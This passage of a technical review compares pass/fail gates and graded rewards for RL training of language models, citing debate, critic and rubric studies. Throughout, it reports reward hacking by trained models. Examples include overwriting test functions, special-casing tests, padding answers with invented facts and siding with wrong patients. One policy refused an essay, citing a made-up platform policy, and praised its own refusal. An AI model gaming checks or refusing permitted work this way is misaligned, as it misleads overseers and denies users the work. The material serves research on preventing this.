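If a milder critic had left every solution with six more votes, the rewards would have been 1, 0.875 and 0.75. The advantages would have been the same, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The gate would have accepted all eight solutions instead of rejecting them all.

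A fixed gate fails in this situation even if the votes still contain useful information. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that a correct solution wins each vote only 10% of the time and a wrong one 2%. If the votes are independent, a correct solution wins at least five of eight about once in 2,300 attempts, so imitation has almost nothing to train on. In a group of four correct and four wrong solutions, at least one of the 64 votes favours a solution 98% of the time. GRPO therefore usually has a difference in reward to learn from, and on average that difference favours the correct solutions. With only one vote per solution, all eight solutions would lose 61% of the time, so averaging several votes is especially useful.

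A developer could fix the gate by lowering the pass mark or by accepting the best few solutions in each group. The second option turns the gate into a comparative signal.

Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weak judge. Later in training, the critic invented arithmetic errors, which the judge believed, and the judge became less reliable. The proposer soon stopped following its instruction, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate with the same judge.

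The ranking remains useful only while correct solutions lose fewer votes than wrong ones. If the critic wins every vote, all rewards are zero and the proposer learns nothing. The ranking can also reflect how hard a text is to attack. A vague essay may lose fewer votes than a specific one because it gives the critic less to object to, and training would then make essays vaguer.

### Choosing the better of two solutions

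Kenton and colleagues also tried a comparative reward without a critic. They showed the judge two separately sampled solutions to the same problem and asked it to pick the better one. The preferred solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped a correct solution would help the judge see what was wrong with an incorrect one.

The policy instead hacked this reward faster than it hacked the judge's verdicts on single solutions. According to the paper, the pairwise reward trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge preferred, but those preferences depended on more than correctness. The comparison used seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgments, so extra judging did not cause the difference.

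In this preliminary experiment, the researchers trained on the full dataset without holding out validation problems and did not examine in detail what the policy had learned. The experiment also had no critic, so it can't show whether a debate between two rival solutions would be hacked as quickly.

The result may arise partly because math solutions are either right or wrong. If 70% of solutions are right and the judge compares two at random, exactly one is right only 42% of the time. In the other 58%, both are right or both are wrong, but the judge still has to pick a winner, so style and presentation are likely to decide the reward. A reliable judge that scores each solution separately would give two correct ones the same reward, regardless of style.

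Essays are seldom simply right or wrong, and two essays on the same prompt usually differ in quality. A judge forced to choose between them should therefore decide on style alone less often. This may be one reason why Pref-GRPO found the opposite for images, where comparisons reduced reward hacking.

### A critic that has to name a checkable flaw

In a debate before a judge, the critic is rewarded for any objection that the judge believes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on an external check instead. The critic reads an output and names one requirement that it probably fails, such as getting a date right in a biography or handling an unusual input in a program. A validator tests only that requirement. If the output fails, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

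Let $R(y,c)$ be 1 if output $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. An output meets every requirement when the smallest of these values is 1, so the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{c} R(y,c)\Big].$$

Finding the minimum directly would mean checking every requirement. The critic tries to find it with one check by picking the requirement most likely to score 0.

Each debate gives the policy a reward of 1 or 0, but as the critic improves, the average reward changes from a grade into a strict pass/fail verdict. Suppose a biography makes 27 claims, three of them false. A critic that picked claims at random would give an average reward of 24/27, or 0.89, the share of claims that are true. A perfect critic would always pick a false claim, so the biography would always get 0, as it would from a gate that allows no errors.

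Wu and colleagues trained both models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Each pair had one output that passed and one that failed. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a reward model that gives the whole text one score.

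| Training signal | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC produced a slightly higher share of true claims than checking every claim did, with less than a fifth of the checks. Its biographies contained slightly fewer true claims in total, so its main advantage is needing fewer checks. At the start of training, the share of true claims briefly fell to 64.1% because the critic had not yet learned to find errors.

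On programming tasks, the critic proposed test cases. RLAC raised the average benchmark score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that ran the existing tests reached 52.3. RLAC executed 192,000 test cases during training, compared with 7.86 million for the other method.

The critic had to keep learning for this to work. When Wu and colleagues froze it while training the smaller Qwen3-4B on biographies, the policy reached a slightly higher share of true claims than with a trained critic (82.5% versus 81.7%), but it did so by making fewer claims, with 17.8 true ones per biography instead of 21.6. By the end, only about 19% of the claims the frozen critic picked were false, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. Picking at random would have given about 17.5%, the share of all claims in the test biographies that were false.

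Kenton and colleagues likewise found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic under best-of-n. These results may be compatible, because best-of-n never updates the proposer, so the proposer can't learn to avoid the errors a fixed critic checks for.

The validator also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. A critic can find the claim most likely to be false, but the policy learns to be accurate only if something can check that claim.

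### Training debaters on reading questions

Earlier work trained debaters to help a judge answer questions, instead of training a proposer to give better answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended the correct answer and another defended a wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

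The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the debaters after this training than before it. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such trend. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story. Replies to the opponent seemed to matter little, because judges were just as accurate after debates with only one turn.

The experiment also compared graded and binary training signals from the same judge. Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches the judge preferred. Arnesen and colleagues instead used the judge's confidence in the debater's side after each speech, $C_0$ and $C_1$, to set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

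$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(C_0-C_1)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 7$, the value used for debate, judge confidences of 0.52 after one speech and 0.50 after another give a target preference of 53.5% for the first speech, so the pair has little effect on training. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give a target of 98.5%. A binary label would treat both preferences as certain.

After one round of training, models trained on two transformed versions of the judge's confidence won 71% and 67% of debates against the model trained on binary labels. The model trained directly on the confidence narrowly beat both. Keeping the size of the judge's preference therefore helped the debaters win. But the debaters were trained to win over the judge, and this comparison did not measure whether the graded signal also made judgments more accurate. Kenton and colleagues' pairwise reward also trained the policy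 efficiently towards the judge's preferences, and the policy hacked it faster.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) later tried to train a more elaborate form of debate, called prover–estimator debate. It is designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error inside a complicated argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the smaller claim where it predicts the estimator's probability is most wrong, and the process repeats on that claim until one is simple enough for a trusted model to check.

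Guan and Hou used reading questions from the same dataset as Arnesen and colleagues, and began with one-billion-parameter models. They trained the estimator to match its probabilities to the checked answers, and used GRPO to train the prover to expose the estimator's mistakes. Neither improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

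The paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argues that small scale is not the only cause, but the evidence for this is limited. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting model stayed almost flat, which means the prover barely changed during training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a prover would do if it did learn from these incentives. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed similarly noisy results, but the largest ran for only 120 iterations, which took four days.

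### How close are these tasks to open-ended writing?

Of these tasks, the biographies in RLAC come closest to open-ended writing. The policy can write them in many ways, but the reward covers only factual accuracy, which the validator can check against Wikipedia. Programs can also take many forms, but tests can show whether they work. The reading experiments produce free-form arguments about questions with a known answer, and the mathematics experiments score a single final answer.

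In a post about their results, Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate could supply rewards for "fuzzy" goals, such as writing code that is maintainable as well as correct. They warn in their paper that when there is no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones.

The critic's work was harder in their mathematics task than it would be for essays, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even after the critic exposed such a step, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. In an essay, a faulty argument is a defect in the output, and the judge can count it against the essay directly.

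Quibbling is likely to be a bigger problem for essays than for math problems. A math problem has few ambiguities, but a critic can accuse almost any essay of omitting a consideration or defining a term too loosely. If such an objection reliably wins two votes out of eight, the critic earns a reward of 0.25 without finding a serious flaw. The penalty to the proposer cancels within the group if the objection works equally well against every essay, but if it works better against ambitious essays, the proposer learns to write cautious ones.

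## Which design leaves more room for reward hacking?

Debate makes it harder to fool the judge, but some exploits still get through. How far an exploit spreads depends on how much more reward it earns than an honest good output, how hard training optimises that reward, and how common the exploit is compared with good outputs. A gate gives every passing output the same reward, so an exploit that passes earns no more than an honest good output. The gate gives much less protection when good outputs are rare or honest attempts often fail.

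### One exploit under each design

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's outputs are good, 0.1% are exploits that fool the judge, and the rest are poor. A consistent gate accepts the good outputs and the exploits. If the policy learns to imitate the accepted outputs perfectly, exploits make up 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, of what it writes. Further rounds of filtering and imitation don't change that share.

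Now suppose a graded judge gives exploits 1.0, good outputs 0.9 and poor outputs 0.5. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the target distribution from an earlier section has

$$\frac{\text{exploits}}{\text{good outputs}} = \frac{0.001}{0.1}\,e^{(1.0-0.9)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential factor is only 2.7, but at $\beta = 0.02$ it is 148, and exploits outnumber good outputs by about three to two. In general, if exploits score $m$ more than good outputs and the policy starts with $R$ good outputs per exploit, exploits outnumber good outputs once $\beta$ falls below $m/\ln R$, which is 0.0217 here.

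For best-of-n, the size of the margin doesn't matter. It keeps an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

Pass/fail gates can also favour exploits. If a gate accepts 90% of good outputs and every exploit, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to good outputs by 1/0.9. Starting from one exploit per 100 good outputs, exploits become as common as good outputs after $\ln 100/\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 44, rounds.

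The table shows the share of final outputs that are exploits. The last column repeats the calculation with good outputs starting at 0.1%, the same share as exploits.

| Design | Good outputs start at 10% | Good outputs start at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that accepts both, any number of rounds | 1.0% | 50% |
| Gate that accepts 90% of good outputs, 10 rounds | 2.8% | 74% |
| Same gate, 44 rounds | 51% | 99% |
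| Graded reward, β = 0.1 | 2.3% | 12% |
| Graded reward, β = 0.05 | 6.9% | 85% |
| Graded reward, β = 0.02 | 60% | 99% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-1000 | 63% | 63% |

In the last column, the graded reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and best-of-10 produce fewer exploits than the gate, but only because most of their outputs are still poor.

GRPO's normalisation weakens any penalty when scores are close together. In a group of seven good drafts and one exploit, it turns the exploit's margin of 0.1 into 3.0, so a penalty of 0.6 restrains the policy no more than a penalty of 0.02 would with the raw scores. The pass/fail gate passes all eight drafts, so every advantage is zero.

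### When honest attempts often fail

The 1% result assumes that training can make good outputs more likely on every prompt. That assumption fails on prompts where the policy can't produce a good output, and a gate can then be hacked completely even though it gives exploits no extra reward.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. A loophole in the test program let a solution replace the test function with its own. A solution received 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. *SimHack* (2026), which studies the same kind of loophole, writes out such a reward, which gives the full amount for either a correct solution or a successful exploit. The untrained model did not use the loophole, but all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs without safeguards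 ended with more exploits than correct solutions.

A policy that tries to write a correct program can fail. Around the time hacking took over, about 35% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt compiles, an honest attempt earns $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 = 1.55$ points on average, while replacing the test function always earns 3.5. In the model above, this is like a gate that accepts 35% of honest attempts and every exploit. Exploits that start a hundred times rarer than honest attempts would then catch up in four to five rounds instead of 44. On problems the policy never solves, only exploits pass.

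Making the problems easier reduced the hacking. Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without safeguards, all runs on the hardest set and 60% of runs on the easiest ended in hacking. The hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

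An exploit can spread even if it earns less than a good answer. In a medical task from the same study, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The policy earned 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It learned to agree with patients, which earns 0.75 on average if done every time. Trying to answer correctly earns more only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time.

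For essays, the pass mark determines how often attempts fail when they don't exploit the grader. A higher mark increases the training pressure both to write better essays and to exploit the grader, and what the policy learns depends on which is easier.

### How hard the learner optimises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the classic evidence on optimisation pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses to ordinary language prompts. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold model scored the results.

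With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a' - b' \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the score peaks at best-of-100, it returns to its starting level at about five million samples. For reinforcement learning, it returns to that level when the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

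Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain in proxy score, so the slower fall in its gold score as KL divergence grows doesn't show that it is safer. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher gold peak. Both methods used the same graded scores, so the comparison is between optimisers and provides no evidence about gates.

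The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy systematically overrated some high-scoring outputs. Ordinary random noise in the proxy would only have made the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward of best-of-n usually peaked and then declined, though with some proxies it fell from the start. A softer version of best-of-n, which doesn't always pick the top-scoring output, kept the true reward near its peak when the strength of selection was well chosen.

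A KL penalty gave limited protection in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalised the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes to their parameters. They reason that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk, such as a format that confuses the judge. In one test, a small judge with access to the true answers graded grade-school mathematics. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed, but the gradient penalty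 prevented this. The theory covers only sharp errors, so it offers no protection against a judge that reliably overrates a broad style.

### Can a KL penalty stop extreme scores?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs mistakenly scores 1,000 and the rest score about 0. A policy that produces that output once in a thousand raises its average reward by 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.006 nats. If an error of 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs, producing it once in 10,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0008 nats. With ever larger errors, the required divergence approaches zero, so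 the policy's average reward can grow without limit while its outputs barely change overall. If the probability of large errors falls exponentially or faster, as in a normal distribution, the required divergence no longer approaches zero.

A gate with a rising pass mark fails for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scoring errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of passing outputs falls back to the starting policy's average as the mark rises without limit.

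They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores that were mostly close to normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would require 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the search found no text that would raise the average reward much with little divergence. For a judge with a capped scale, the main danger is that strong optimisation amplifies a small but consistent preference for exploits, as shown in the table.

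### Judges of open-ended answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied Gao and colleagues' design to instructions with no checkable answer. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its 0-to-9 ratings, then used those judges to train, with GRPO, three language models of four to eight billion parameters. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which gives a finer signal than a single digit.

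Policies hacked every judge that rated answers without reasoning first. Most policies eventually reached the maximum rating from the judge used to train them, while the gold judge's rating fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's rating peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

When the training judges reasoned before rating, the gold judge's ratings rose and stayed high, but the trained model had learned to fool the gold judge too. Asked for an essay on habits for success, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused, claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays, and marked the end of its response. It then added an assessment praising the refusal and invented the text of the policy. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy did not help.

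The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which compares answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4.1 gave this policy 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A model can appear to improve under two strong evaluators while refusing to do the task, so a developer training on essays needs people to read some of the outputs.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on win rates within each group of answers, which took about six times as long, but this comparative reward did not prevent hacking. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked the reward again. With a reasoning judge, the policy invented extra requirements for the task and met them, which made the rival answer look incomplete. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, compared with 39.1% on hard prompts for the policy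 trained on ratings. The comparison judge was twice as large, so the difference can't be attributed to comparison alone.

The study had no gate. A gate using the same trained judge would also have accepted the fake refusals, because they earned close to the maximum rating. But if the policy's honest answers already passed, a gate might have made the policy less likely to develop the strategy, because a refusal with a higher rating would earn no extra reward. Liu and colleagues saw the gold judge's ratings rise rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, which suggests that the strategy was rare at first and spread after the policy first produced it.

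A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well the policies trained with it would perform. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. Yet the gold judge rated the policies trained with the reasoning judge far higher.

### Rubrics leave two openings

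A rubric divides a broad judgment into specific criteria, which should leave less room for a judge's tastes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that rubrics designed to tell excellent responses apart substantially reduce over-optimisation. Such rubrics directly address the weakness of a graded reward by improving the judge's ranking of the best responses, which a gate ignores. However, when Liu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge, its agreement rose to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it.

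In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. Three frontier models from different companies graded the results.

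The exploitation rate measures the training judge's errors on criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these new credits that all three frontier models reject.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

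Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was false. The policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The judges made ordinary mistakes. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed a point the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was almost the same. A stronger judge would therefore leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but of the same kinds.

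The second problem remained even with accurate grading. On medical questions, the frontier models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but their ratings fell by 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness on a 1-to-7 scale.

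Criteria that rewarded the presence of content carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The policy could usually raise its reward by adding another fact or disclaimer, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this, and they trained each configuration only once. Wong and colleagues saw a similar failure with a reward that summed scores for the detail, accuracy and quality of biographies. The policy added detail by inventing facts.

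A gate on the total rubric score would stop rewarding additions once a response passed. But Mahmoud and colleagues' policy met only 42.5% of the presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%. If the pass mark were well above that level, adding material would still be the easiest way to pass. If it were below that level, padded answers would pass along with concise ones. Either way, the gate couldn't penalise errors the rubric doesn't cover.

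Since the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, developers need another way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs no second judge, but it can't detect a flaw in the rubric.

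Other work instead tries to remove the flaws that a policy can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy does not train on a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training begins. These methods could make a graded reward safer, and they could equally improve the score that a gate uses.

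### Is perfect filtering enough?

Even a gate that rejected every exploit might not prevent reward hacking. The 2025 post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which a model hacked more after training only on honest solutions.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which a solution could pass only by special-casing that test's input. During sampling, a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and the model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked many of the remaining 146 by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the prompt that encouraged special-casing.

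The trained model special-cased its solutions more often than the original did on new problems of the same kind. The hack rate fell when the researchers kept the hack-encouraging prompt during fine-tuning, so the increase came from what the model learned to do without that prompt. Half of the honest solutions included reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training the model to imitate these solutions reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code that followed it.

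The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model tested, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

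The result doesn't favour graded rewards over pass/fail gates, since a policy gradient also reinforces the reasoning in a high-scoring output. The result matters most to a developer who samples essays under one prompt and trains under another, for example by including the judge's rubric in the sampling prompt and removing it for training. An essay can pass without exploiting a flaw in the gate even if its reasoning is mostly about pleasing the judge.

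Filtering training data often reduces reward hacking. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes it as effective, citing methods that discard preference pairs with unreliable reward gaps or suspicious lengths. Those methods select data for several kinds of training, so their success isn't evidence that imitating only outputs that pass a gate is safer than training on a graded reward.

### The missing comparison

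No published experiment appears to compare a gate with a graded reward while keeping the judge and the amount of optimisation the same. Some earlier experiments come close. Chen and colleagues put a threshold on a graded factuality score, but usefulness still fell. Pref-GRPO converted one model's image scores into win rates, which reduced the drift towards dark images.

Wong and colleagues provide another partial comparison by using the same monitor, a model that detects reward hacking, in three ways: a penalty proportional to its score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening, which drops flagged outputs from training. Stronger signals suppressed hacking better overall. However, when the proportional penalty had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model ended up writing only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. Screening prevented one way of evading a monitor that read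 the model's internal activations, but the model still hacked in some runs. Screening had no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

Here the less informative signal was not generally safer. Screening gives a detected exploit no penalty, and an undetected one still earns the full reward. But the monitor checked only for hacking, while the tests continued to reward correct programs. The three designs also differed in how much the monitor contributed to the total reward. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how best to use a hacking detector than about whether a judge of quality should give verdicts or grades.

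A direct test would be to train one copy of a policy on a judge's scores and another on pass/fail verdicts derived from those scores, with people or a stronger evaluator grading the outputs throughout. It would be difficult to decide when both copies had been optimised equally. Gao and colleagues showed that the same KL divergence can represent very different amounts of progress under different methods, and an average score can't be matched directly with a pass rate. Comparing the highest true quality each design reaches, and how quickly quality falls afterwards, would avoid choosing a single stopping point.

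## Can a gate and a graded reward be combined?

When all eight drafts pass a gate, or all eight fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them. A graded reward avoids that problem, but high scores on other qualities can outweigh a serious fault. Several methods combine the two signals, and how well they work depends on where the judge makes mistakes.

### Grading within each side of the gate

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a gate to decide which answers deserve more reward and a reward model only to rank the answers on each side of it. Their method, HERO, was designed for mathematics. A program checks each final answer, which splits the group into passes and fails, and HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each part. If $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in a part to 1 for the highest, the reward is

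$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails,}\\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The table shows this for four invented answers.

| Answer | Program's verdict | Reward model's score | HERO reward | Advantage, verdict only | Advantage, score only | Advantage, HERO |
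|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 8 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| B | Pass | 4 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −0.61 | +0.90 |
| C | Fail | 9 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +1.14 | −0.90 |
| D | Fail | 2 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.31 | −1.09 |

Training on the scores alone would reinforce C, a wrong answer, more than any other answer, and would discourage B, a right answer. HERO discourages C, but less than it discourages D.

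HERO also weights the prompts. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for one prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}.$$

The main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2 with $k = 5$, while the appendix gives limits of 0.4 and 3 with $k = 6$. With the first set, a prompt with an average spread of scores gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a spread half a point wider gets 1.89. The formula measures only how much the scores differ, so a problem that every attempt fails in the same way would get a low weight, even though Tao and colleagues describe the heavily weighted prompts as the harder ones.

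The paper's formula multiplies the reward by the weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the weight, because the division removes any constant factor within a group. The weight can therefore affect training only if it multiplies the advantage instead, or if the implementation skips the division. In the paper's ablation, weighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on problems with easily checked answers and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check.

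The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks, followed by average accuracy on two hard-to-check ones, where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

| Training problems | Program's verdict only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
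| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row. On a weaker eight-billion-parameter model, it beat the better of the two baselines by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The reward-model results for the hard-to-check and mixed training sets are identical on all four easily checked benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. The "hard to check" training problems are ones for which a generated answer failed the program's check, so some of them may be hard to solve rather than hard to check.

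Adding the two signals worked much less well. A weighted sum of the verdict and the score reached at most 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, almost the same as the verdict alone (58.3% and 61.0%). In a sum, a high score can lift a wrong answer above a right one, which HERO's separate ranges prevent.

Much of HERO's gain came from grading the failing answers. When passing answers received a flat reward and failing ones received graded rewards, accuracy on HardVerify-Math rose from 62.2% to 68.4%. This may be because the program rejects many correct answers that it can't parse, and the reward model can rank those above the other failures.

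### What happens when an exploit passes

HERO depends on a gate that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues compared possible gates on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems. One version of the program accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. At its strictest setting, a reward model with a pass mark accepted 62.4% of the right answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones. At its most lenient, it accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. A gate for essays would have to rely on a judge, so its errors would probably be more like the reward model's. The paper compared HERO with language models used as pass/fail judges, but didn't test them as HERO's gate.

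If an exploit passes such a gate, the reward model ranks it alongside the good outputs. This makes little difference in a group with both passes and failures, because the best and worst passing outputs are only 0.1 apart. But suppose all eight outputs pass, and the reward model scores the exploit 8 and the other seven 7. HERO gives the exploit 1.05 and the others 0.95, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation again enlarges this small lead, to an advantage of +2.65. In groups where all the verdicts agree, HERO with ordinary GRPO is equivalent to training on the reward model's scores, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

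Leaving out the division would restore the limit. The exploit's advantage would then be 0.0875, while a passing output in an evenly mixed group gets about 0.5. A developer who uses HERO on essays should probably make this change, since reward models are easy to exploit when nothing else constrains them. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. The results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this reward, so it must come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run.

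### Checking requirements and comparing quality

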